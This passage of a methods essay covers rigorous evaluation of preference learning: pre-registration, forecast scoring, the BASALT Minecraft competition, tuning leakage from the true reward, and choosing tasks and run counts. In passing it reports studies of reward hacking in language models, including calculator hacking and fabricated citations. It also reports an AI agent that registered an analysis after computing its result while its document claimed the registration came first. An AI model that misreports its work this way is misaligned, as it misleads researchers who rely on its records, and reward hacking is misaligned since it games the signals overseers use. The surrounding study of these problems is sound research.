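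The model's accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting facts from financial filings, by 3.52 points at writing commands for software tools, and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. Under the plan, the 3.52-point loss counted as a failure because one of the margins of error extended past the 5-point limit. Without a written rule, a researcher could have looked only at the loss itself and reported that the model had kept the skill.

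Yuan also decided in advance which differently formatted answers would count as correct, such as "1" for "Item 1". Partway through training, the model's extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching and 98.8% under this rule. If Yuan had chosen between the two scoring methods after seeing these results, that choice would have determined whether the paper reported a collapse.

Readers need to be able to trust the date of a prediction as much as its text. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" refers to files on the researchers' own system. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) likewise relies on a private repository, and discloses that nobody outside can confirm the time. Both projects recorded a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file. A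 hash shows that the text is unaltered, but it doesn't show when the text was written unless the researchers publish the hash at the time.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies that an AI agent designed and ran under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed its result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The paper discloses this and withdraws the document. A public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted dates each entry itself, and researchers can keep the entry private until they publish.

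### Scoring forecasts

A single miss doesn't show that a forecast of 80% was wrong, because one such forecast in five should miss. The usual way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator predicts four failures with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, and all of them happen except the third. The score is

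$$\frac{0.2^2+0.3^2+0.9^2+0.4^2}{4}=\frac{0.04+0.09+0.81+0.16}{4}=0.275$$

Someone who always said 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The confident miss accounts for almost three quarters of the total, and if the third failure had happened too, the score would have been 0.075. Four forecasts are therefore too few to judge a forecaster. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tests whether a program can predict misalignment from a model's training data, uses 426 test cases.

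People can also get a good Brier score by predicting only things that are almost certain. Ten correct forecasts at 95% give a nearly perfect score of 0.0025 but may be uninformative. Comparing the forecasts with those of a simple rule addresses this problem.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release. They based the forecasts on how often each kind occurred when the model continued real conversations from an earlier model's users. They registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would beat a rule that assumed no change from the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average, so the results didn't support the hypothesis. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking,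 which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7.

A second registered hypothesis did better. The forecasts beat estimates from OpenAI's usual test prompts on six of nine kinds of disallowed content, although the result was only just statistically significant. Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the forecasting program after release, so these were not true pre-release forecasts.

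### What is known about pre-registration

The most striking evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had entered their measures in a public registry before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

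Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without a declared main measure, their researchers could have presented those results as the main finding. Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% afterwards, so tougher comparisons can't explain it. Drug companies supported almost all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common.

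The comparison still can't isolate the effect of registration, because every trial after 2000 was registered and none of the earlier ones were. Fewer effective heart drugs may have reached testing in the later period. Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, and 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000, so some researchers may have registered when their trial was well under way. The twelve positive secondary results are stronger evidence than the drop, because they show how often researchers could have claimed a positive result by choosing a different outcome.

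Legal requirements can also make researchers publish their results. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* covers 183 trials behind new heart and diabetes drugs in the United States. After a federal law on registration and reporting, the share of trials with results in the public registry rose from 28% to 90%.

Machine learning has no comparable record. The NeurIPS conference hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they used "pre-registration" to mean that reviewers accept a paper before the researchers run the experiments. Most other fields call this a registered report. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) also assumes that reviewers assess the plan. Registered reports protect against journals that reject negative results, but they require willing reviewers. Researchers can file a dated plan without any reviewers.

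Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, developed a template for the simpler kind. It has two parts because machine-learning researchers normally try several models before choosing one. Before any training, the researcher writes down the question, data, measure of success and comparison methods. After choosing a model but before using the test data, the researcher records the model's details and any changes to the first part.

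The researchers tried the template on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a specific choice, such as how to fill in missing answers. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, which would have been harmless only with a rule for reporting both. Afterwards, all but one saw benefits in the template. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data, for example by adjusting the model and testing again. Unless fully reported, such steps would make the final score too optimistic.

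The study shows that the template catches vague plans, but it had six students and no comparison group, so it can't show that pre-registration makes published results more reliable. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, warns against treating registration as a stamp of good science and calls it "an honor system".

### Registered studies of language models

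Pre-registered studies of preference learning are still rare. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require pre-registration. The examples here, including Yuan's, are from 2026 and study language models rather than robots or games.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which for some of them included learning from preferences. The main registered prediction was that the share of fabricated citations would rise most where fabrication is most tempting. The share rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but not in the predicted pattern. With the original twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect, so failing to find it was weak evidence against it. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised the chance to 83%, and still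 did not find the effect.

Another result from the same study shows why a large effect can be uninformative. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the trained assistants than in the untrained models. Reward hacking would produce this effect, but so would simply obeying the request, as Naboulsi acknowledges. The result is likely under both explanations, so it barely changes the odds between them.

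*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) has a better record. Before 16 training runs, the researchers predicted whether a countermeasure would hold reward hacking below 2% or leave it at 10% or more, and 13 of the predictions were correct. The gap between the thresholds kept borderline results from counting as successes. They expected one run to stay below 2%, but it ended at 2.19%, and they reported that it had fallen short.

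Experience with a measurement doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a paper on automatic methods for improving prompts, reports 18 predictions that researchers registered for follow-up studies after working extensively with their measurements. Five came true, nine failed and four were partly right. The researchers counted one of the main predictions as a miss, even though recalculating the threshold after the result would have made it a success.

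Some plans include decisions made after seeing some of the data, and *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) shows how to report this. Its appendix separates decisions made before any data existed, after some data but before the relevant data, and after the result. It also lists predictions that turned out wrong, including one that a stage of preference training would make the model's answers worse.

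### The BASALT competition

The most public forecast about preference learning in games came from a Minecraft competition. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) announced it in July 2021, months before there were any results. Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players explore, gather materials and build things. The organisers chose four tasks that a person can describe in a paragraph but that a programmer would struggle to score:

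- **FindCave:** find a natural cave.
- **MakeWaterfall:** create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen beside a village house and lure two animals of the same kind into it.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, expected good performance to require learning from human feedback, by which they meant any information from people about the goal, including demonstrations as well as preferences. They also expected the winners to use the recordings of human players that they supplied. Around the same time, the organisers predicted that neither hand-written rewards nor hand-written rules for how to act would be enough unless a team spent a very large amount of time on them. They were less sure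 that rules would fail than that rewards would, and had dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to solve by hand.

The competition's rules made this a fair test. Teams could use any technique, including hand-written rewards and rules, as long as they didn't extract hidden information from the game's software. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one. A rating system similar to chess ratings turned thousands of these choices into a score for each task, and the final result was the average of the four scores. The tasks had no true reward that teams could tune their agents on.

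*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, combined learned and hand-engineered parts. One network, trained on images labelled by people, recognised features such as caves and animals. A second network learned to navigate by imitating the human players. Hand-written rules decided when to switch between subtasks and carried out the steps that the networks couldn't learn. In FindCave, for instance, a script ended the attempt once the first network predicted with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave. The second-placed team, Obsidian, trained its agents only by imitating the recordings.

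The third-placed team, NotYourRL, based its approach on the 2017 preference method. Its reward model predicted the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on that reward didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team dropped the reward model and used only imitation in its final entry.

The team ran out of time to collect human preferences, so a program labelled the clips by three rules: a human player's clip beats the agent's, the agent's beats a random policy's, and a later clip beats an earlier one. A reward model could score well on such labels by recognising how human players move, without learning what a waterfall is. The result is still a useful warning about relying on accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, as is the spinning arm that Tien and colleagues found.

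The results mostly fit the organisers' forecast. All three winning teams learned from human data, and no team came close to solving the tasks. Even in FindCave, the easiest task, the best agents succeeded much less often than people, and nobody made much progress on BuildVillageHouse. But the forecast was about human feedback in general, and imitation was what helped. None of the top teams used live human feedback during training.

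This evidence is weaker than it looks, and the table of items above would have exposed why. The organisers didn't define "enough", so a win by a team using only scripts could have counted for or against their forecast. The exception for teams that spent a very long time also made the forecast hard to refute. The prediction that winners would use the recordings was safe, because the recordings were free and came with working code for imitating them. The retrospective doesn't mention a purely hand-written entry, and testing a forecast that hand-written agents will lose requires at least one serious attempt to build one.

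The next year's competition results supported the forecast less. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that the winner, GoUp, again mixed learning with scripts but relied more on the scripts. GoUp used learned networks to find a flat site but built the house with hard-coded routines for pillars, walls and doors. The table gives average scores over the four tasks and scores for the house alone.

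| Agent | Average score | House |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert human players | 2.17 and 2.43 | 2.28 and 2.34 |
| GoUp (learned parts and scripts) | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS (imitation and human preferences) | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (reward model from preferences) | −0.38 | −0.31 |

No other team scored above 0.04 on the house-building task. The entry with hand-written building routines was therefore far ahead on the task the organisers had considered hardest, though still well below the human players. Both teams that tried to learn a reward from preferences averaged slightly less than the baseline. Their methods were new and difficult to get working with a large pretrained model, so these results are weak evidence of what preference learning could do with more time.

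A more precise forecast would have been: "We are 80% confident that no agent whose behaviour is entirely hand-written will beat the imitation baseline on any of the four tasks, as judged by at least 500 human comparisons per task." The organisers could have commissioned such an agent. Somebody could still run this test, since the tasks are now a permanent benchmark. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues) describes it.

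### Objections to registering predictions

Researchers may protect their reputations by registering only safe predictions. Dating the predictions doesn't prevent this, but it helps to also state how likely the failure would be if the proposed mechanism were wrong. A failure rated 95% likely if the mechanism is right and 90% likely if it is wrong is hard to present as a test. It is better still if someone who doubts the mechanism supplies the second figure. Half of the 18 predictions in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* failed, which also shows that researchers don't always play safe.

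A more serious problem is that researchers can run an experiment first and register it afterwards. Pilot runs are legitimate and often necessary, because nobody can set a sensible threshold for an environment they have never used. The plan should list any pilot runs, and the main test should use new ones. Yuan, for example, disclosed that six of the eight random seeds were new when the plan was fixed. But new seeds offer little protection if the pilot runs have already revealed the result, so predicting results in an environment that somebody else will build later is safer.

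Thomas and colleagues suggest an equivalent for language models, which is to register the experiment now and run it on the next suitable model released. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some of which still produced a false effect. Across 20 models from four companies, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next in about 73% of cases. They registered the experiment after testing the first 14 models and before the other six came out. On the first model released after registration, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model no longer did.

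Checking whether an effect holds on the next model suits claims about language models in general. It can't test a claim about one particular model, and an effect that disappears on the next model may have been real but specific to the old one. About a quarter of the false effects also survived this check, so one confirmation isn't proof. For work that wasn't preregistered, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends a safeguard that takes less work, which is for reviewers to ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

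Registration can also slow down exploratory work. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said that registration made their work more stressful and their projects longer, although on balance they recommended it. Two of the six students in the study by Hofman and colleagues worried about the time it would take, and one thought it would limit creativity. Another realised that he couldn't have registered some of his earlier discoveries about language models, because he hadn't known what he was looking for.

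Exploratory work doesn't need to be registered, as long as the paper calls it exploratory. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), an unregistered, exploratory first study suggested hypotheses, which registered studies then tested. A plan can also change once work has begun. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which includes preference training, the researchers published a list of departures from their plan. They had used 287 requests instead of 300, fixed bugs, dropped one check and changed how they calculated their margins of error. Because of the last change, they repeated the calculation in a way closer to the original plan and reported that all ten main differences remained.

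## Tuning without the true reward and deciding how many environments to use

An evaluator who has registered every prediction can still favour a method by adjusting its settings while watching the true reward. Settings are numbers chosen by the researcher, not learned by the algorithm, such as the size of the reward model or the number of preference questions. On a simulated task, a researcher can easily try 20 combinations and keep the one that earns the most true reward. A real user can't do this because they have no true reward to look at, so scores from settings chosen this way tend to overstate how well the method will work in use.

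### How the true reward leaks into the settings

The true reward can easily influence results through the choice of how many reward networks to use and how large to make them. Shin and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which pair of segments to ask about next, disagreement and information gain. Both can use an ensemble, a group of reward networks trained on the same answers. On Hopper-medium, information gain scored higher with 3 networks (1,088.8 against 1,024.5) and with 14 (1,128.6 against 1,099.8), but disagreement scored higher with 7 (1,116.1 against 1,092.2). The researchers used 7 in their main experiments and say they chose it to balance speed and accuracy. Someone who chose the number by the true reward could have made either rule score higher. Each score summarises only three runs, so the differences may be due to chance, but picking the highest-scoring setting still makes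 a method look better.

The number of questions is a less obvious setting. Shin and colleagues used 5 rounds of questions on the smaller maze, 10 on the larger maze and the traffic task, and 15 on HalfCheetah, based on how complex they judged each task to be. A user with a new task would have to guess. On HalfCheetah-random, disagreement scored 31.1 with 5 questions per round, 41.6 with 10 and 32.5 with 20. More answers should not lower the score, and the researchers think it probably fell because they had tuned other settings for 10.

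Policies can also get worse during training, so the score depends on when training stops. Most researchers report the score at the end, but some report the highest score at any point, which in effect uses the true reward to choose when to stop. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that this difference explained most of the apparent lead of one Atari algorithm, CURL, over another, DER. CURL's published result used the highest score, and when they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far higher than that result.

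Choosing among runs has a similar effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. PEBBLE's scores on Walker had a standard deviation of 0.18, so reporting the best of five would add about 0.21 to its average of 0.74. Trying 25 equally good settings once each and reporting the best adds almost two standard deviations. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this inflation, but the setting was still chosen using the true reward.

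Researchers can use the true reward without thinking of it as tuning. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) is a typical case. The researchers say they didn't tune one setting because 0.1 gave good results on each of their five tasks, but someone had to look at those results to know that.

Unequal tuning effort is a further problem. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of training language models on ratings and preferences, searched 75 combinations of settings for the algorithm PPO but only six or eight for other algorithms. The paper's explanation, that PPO was more sensitive to its settings, is fair, but a user who can try only eight combinations may not get PPO's published score.

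The best measurement of the leak comes from imitation learning, where the true reward is also supposed to be unknown. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 policies with three algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. They simulated practitioners who each tried 25 combinations of settings and kept the best by some criterion. When the practitioners chose by the true reward, all three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. An algorithm that only copies an expert shouldn't beat the expert, so the researchers attribute those results to the selection. On four manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and hammering a nail, all three algorithms did much worse when the practitioners had to choose using only information that imitation learning provides.

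The best permitted criterion measured how closely the situations a policy visited matched those in the expert's recordings, which people who use preference learning usually don't have. They do have the learned reward, but it was a poor guide in the same experiments, partly because its scale varied between runs. They can also measure accuracy on unseen comparisons, but a reward model with 96.6% accuracy still produced the spinning robot arm that Tien and colleagues found.

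Users could instead ask people to compare the finished policies. Eight settings give 28 pairs of policies, so five comparisons per pair would take 140 answers. Shin and colleagues used only 10 to 15 answers to train a policy in each maze. An evaluation that chooses settings this way is fair as long as it counts those 140 answers as part of what the method needs.

### Remedies and their costs

The weakest remedy is to reuse settings from earlier work without changing them. In their experiments on influencing raters, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the learning rates and training lengths from Knox and colleagues throughout, and listed the random seeds for several of their results. This takes no extra work and prevents a new search. But the settings came from the same delivery task, so if the earlier researchers had used the true reward to choose them, the later results would indirectly depend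 on it too.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general problem, since researchers often copy settings from models that did well on the same test. It also cites studies of image recognition and machine-learning competitions that found less harm from reusing tests than is theoretically possible. The other problem is that old settings may not suit a new task. Voelcker and colleagues used published settings on both versions of Hopper, but moderate tuning didn't help with the two failures on the Control Suite version, so those settings may not have been the cause.

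A stronger remedy is to tune on separate environments and freeze the settings before running the test environments. This keeps the test score out of the tuning, but some methods perform much worse. The table shows scores on Ant, a four-legged robot, using settings that Hussenot and colleagues chose by the true reward on a different robot. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Algorithm | Tuned and tested on Ant | Tuned on Hopper, tested on Ant | Tuned and tested on Hopper |
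|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.03 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| Primal Wasserstein imitation | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.18 |

On Ant, adversarial imitation ties for first place with settings tuned on Ant but comes last by a wide margin with settings tuned on Hopper. A user who can't tune on the real task should care more about the second result. Settings chosen on several environments transferred better than settings chosen on one, so a tuning set should contain more than one robot. However, the evaluator can no longer use any environment in that set as a clean test.

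*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), a paper on preferences that change with the situation, shows the problem with applying this remedy only partly. The researchers tuned only in one environment, which protects their results in any other environment. But they chose some settings by accuracy on 10 test rewards, so results on those rewards aren't a clean test.

Language-model researchers often have to settle for separate questions or benchmarks. *REAR* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's answers to a user's preferences without retraining, and checks the method's main setting by choosing it again on a fifth of the data. The chosen value was the same in seven of eight cases, and the change in the eighth moved the score by 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the choice didn't depend on luck with particular questions, but the check still assumes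 that the user can score answers to similar questions.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tuned on AlpacaEval 2 and tested on Arena-Hard, then swapped the two. The value chosen on one benchmark was always the best on the other. Both benchmarks use automatic judges, so the check could miss a setting that scores well only because it suits such judges.

The strongest remedy is to use tasks with no score at all, such as the Minecraft tasks in BASALT. Rohin Shah, one of BASALT's organisers, warned in a newsletter that researchers may be overestimating methods that learn from human feedback because they tune on the true reward. Without a true reward, they can tune only by asking people, as a user would. However, the evaluator has to pay for human judges, and Shah told a reader that repeating the evaluation should give similar but not identical numbers. The cause of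 a failure is also harder to find, because nobody can cheaply run thousands of variations.

Most evaluators will need to combine approaches. They can tune on separate simulated tasks, run the frozen settings on the test tasks with new seeds, and finish with one task that only people can judge. They can also report the score after tuning on the test tasks, labelled as such, so that readers can compare it with the frozen-settings score and see how much the method depends on tuning with a true reward that users won't have.

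### How one task decided a ranking

Clean settings make each score more trustworthy, but the choice of tasks can still determine which method wins. Shin and colleagues showed this when they compared query rules to find out whether choosing questions carefully works better than asking about random pairs.

With the disagreement rule, each reward network votes for the segment it scores higher. If a fraction $p$ votes for segment 1, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the votes split evenly. The program asks about the pair with the most disagreement. Information gain also takes account of how confident each network is:

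$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Here $p_i$ is network $i$'s predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $M$ is the number of networks. Suppose half the networks predict 0.51 and half predict 0.49. The votes split evenly, so disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the gain is only 0.0002 because every prediction is close to 0.5. If the predictions are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, disagreement is still 0.25 but the gain is 0.49. Selecting questions by information gain therefore favors those whose answers will show that some networks are clearly wrong.

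The researchers tried both rules with an ensemble and with dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts. The table gives the scores on the five tasks that passed the trivial-reward check and one that failed it. A random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. The averages are calculated from the printed scores.

| Task | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain | Random pairs |
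|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 | 71.6 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| Flow-merge-random | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 110.1 |
| Kitchen-complete | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 | 79.6 |
| Average of these five | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 | 87.1 |
| Average without Kitchen-complete | 95.7 | 88.2 | 77.8 | 70.4 | 89.0 |
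| HalfCheetah-medium (failed the check) | 103.0 | 100.7 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 102.2 |

With all five tasks, information gain on an ensemble has the highest average. Without Kitchen-complete, it falls to third, slightly below random pairs, and disagreement comes first. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of the five tasks, and information gain has the highest average in the 16 that include Kitchen-complete. Of the other 15, disagreement is highest in 11 and random pairs in 4.

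That task is a weak basis for a ranking. Training on the true reward earned only about 0.3 there, so information gain's 54-point lead over disagreement is less than 0.2 on the task's own scale. Shin and colleagues also calculated interquartile means, which reduce the influence of extreme runs. With three runs, the middle one gets two thirds of the weight and the others a sixth each. By this measure, disagreement beats information gain on Kitchen-complete by 138.5 to 102.8. On Maze2D-medium, disagreement's lead over random pairs shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8.

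In their discussion, Shin and colleagues recommend ensemble disagreement because it was best on three of the five tasks and beat random pairs on all five. Their table supports the first reason but contradicts the second, since random pairs scored 110.1 on Flow-merge and disagreement scored 89.0. Elsewhere in the paper they correctly report that random pairs did best on that task. Flow-merge is the only traffic task among the five, so the mistake affects the only evidence about whether the advantage extends beyond mazes and robots.

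The advantage also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. The scores above come from AWR. With CQL, another offline algorithm, disagreement did worse than random pairs on both mazes, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 on the smaller one and 33.1 against 41.1 on the larger.

A small test with people didn't confirm it either. Six participants each compared 100 pairs of segments from the larger maze, and each rule then selected 15 of those answers. Averaged over the six participants, the policies earned a true reward of 119.8 with random pairs and 117.3 with disagreement, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers, the two rules scored 122.5 and 122.6. They think careful selection needs a larger pool, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with people.

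A constant reward does about as well on HalfCheetah-medium as any of the five ways of choosing questions, so we can't use this task to tell which way is better. Adding tasks like this makes an evaluation look broader without adding much evidence. Disagreement averages 102.7 and information gain 101.7 over all 16 tasks with published scores, but 11 of those tasks had failed the check.

Sometimes a task fails to separate two systems because of the measure used. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that when tests recorded only whether an agent succeeded, two systems tied on about 75% of task instances. Comparing how quickly they made progress reduced the ties to about 35%. An evaluator could try this comparison before discarding a task, as long as speed matters to users. It won't help with a task on which the reward makes no difference.

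### Whether other rankings are as fragile

The two versions of Hopper show that tasks with the same name can support different conclusions. Besides the algorithms that failed on one version, Voelcker and colleagues tested DIAYN, which is designed to learn varied, distinguishable skills without a reward. In the original experiments, where an attempt ended if the robot fell, DIAYN learned various ways of moving. On the Control Suite version, where attempts continue after a fall, it learned to hold different poses. A pose is easy to recognise when the robot stays still, so DIAYN could meet its objective without moving. The varied movement in the original experiments was therefore partly a result of ending attempts after a fall.

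Dehghani and colleagues looked for the same fragility in larger collections. They took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and ranked the models on every possible subset of the tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 subsets of four tasks. For Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, they list four results that each leave out one task, and in two of them the winner differs from that of the full test.

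In their analysis of offline reinforcement learning, the one closest to the work of Shin and colleagues, they ranked seven methods on each task and compared each ranking with the overall one using Kendall's $\tau$. The average was about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine robot-control tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) converts $\tau$ to $(\tau+1)/2$, the chance that two randomly chosen systems appear in the same order in both rankings. The ranking on a typical task therefore agreed with the overall ranking on about 75% to 77% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

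Recent work tries to find small sets of tasks that preserve the ranking from a large set. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) does this for methods that classify time series, such as sensor readings. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests how fast AI agents operate a computer, tries to predict an agent's score on the full OSWorld benchmark from 32 of its tasks. Its preferred selection method had an average error of 4.42 percentage points. Choosing at random within levels of difficulty did nearly as well, at 5.08, while a more elaborate statistical model did worse, at 8.08.

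These results support listing the available tasks, sorting them by difficulty and drawing some at random from each level. A small set that reproduces the ranking of existing methods may still misrank a new method that works differently. Results from a good sample of a benchmark's tasks also may not hold outside that benchmark.

### How many runs and how many environments

More runs make the score on each task more precise. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, whereas most earlier papers on this test had used three or five runs. They found that estimating the median score across the games reliably took 50 to 100 runs. When they compared medians, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Comparing interquartile means took fewer runs.

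Since few researchers can afford that many runs, they should report a range instead of a single number. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) follows this advice with the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

$$\text{mean} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, which measures how much single runs vary, and $n$ is the number of runs. The interval describes the uncertainty in their average. With a standard deviation of 0.18 and three runs, the formula gives ±0.20. This interval is too narrow because three runs give a poor estimate of $s$. The standard correction replaces 1.96 with 4.30, which widens the interval to ±0.45. With ten runs, the corrected interval is ±0.13.

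Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for an average over many tasks. It redraws the runs for each task at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. They found that this works well with ten runs per task but gives overly narrow intervals with three.

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Voelcker and colleagues used 30 runs per algorithm, but more runs on either Hopper environment would only have made the results for that environment more precise. To make a claim about a class of tasks, an evaluator has to treat the tasks as a sample.

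In the comparison by Shin and colleagues, disagreement beat random pairs by 15.3, 14.8, 17.6, −21.1 and 25.4 points on the five tasks. The average lead is 10.4, with a standard deviation of 18.1 between tasks. With the correction for five observations, the 95% interval runs from about −12 to 33, so these tasks don't establish that disagreement is better on average. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size, an evaluator would need roughly

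$$7.85\times\frac{18.1^2}{10.4^2}\approx 24$$

tasks. This assumes that somebody drew the tasks at random from the class of interest. The two mazes are so alike that they probably count for less than two independent tasks.

When computing time is limited, more tasks usually help a general claim more than extra runs do. If the lead varies between tasks with standard deviation $s_{\text{task}}$ and between runs with $s_{\text{run}}$, then with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each, the standard error of the average lead is

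$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{task}}^2}{M}+\frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{MN}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 18 points both between tasks and between runs on the same task, and the budget allows 30 runs. Three tasks with ten runs each give a standard error of 10.9 points, while ten tasks with three runs each give 6.6. The second design is worse for explaining a failure on any one task, because three runs are too few to distinguish a real failure from bad luck. An evaluator can run the method three times on every task, then add runs on the tasks where it seems to fail. The evaluator should report the extra runs separately from the first three, since the early results determined where to add them.

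### Wording the claim

A claim about generality should state the class of tasks, how the evaluator chose tasks from it, everything that stayed fixed, and the exceptions. The table applies this to Shin and colleagues' results.

| Too broad | What the results support |
|---|---|
| Disagreement is the best way to choose questions. | With error-free simulated answers, AWR and three runs per task, disagreement averaged more than random pairs on two mazes, a running robot and a kitchen robot, and less on a traffic task. |
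| Choosing questions carefully saves human effort. | In one maze, with 15 answers from each of six people, disagreement did about as well as random pairs. |
| The advantage holds across offline tasks. | Over five tasks that passed a trivial-reward check, the average lead was 10 points, with a 95% interval from −12 to 33. |

The narrower claims are less exciting, and a reviewer may ask why results on two mazes and a traffic task matter. The evaluator can answer by testing a wider class of tasks, which must be defined before the results are in. The definition should let another researcher list the class's members and sample from them, as "the D4RL datasets on which a constant reward loses at least 20% of the score" does. "Simulated robots" is too vague for this.

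One way to check a claim's wording is to ask which new result would prove it wrong. Voelcker and colleagues propose that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. Someone who claims success on "hopping robots" accepts that standard, so a failure on the Control Suite version counts against the claim. Someone who has run only the Gym version should write "Gym's Hopper, where an attempt ends when the robot falls".

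## Choosing prompts, benchmarks and judges for language models

A language model has no game or robot body to act in, so an evaluator has to assemble its environment from prompts, a starting model and a judge. The prompts set the situations the model faces. The starting model, before preference training, determines which answers training can find and reinforce. The judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, scores the final answers in place of a true reward. Many evaluators also use a reward-model benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers already labelled as better or worse, to test a reward model before using it in training.

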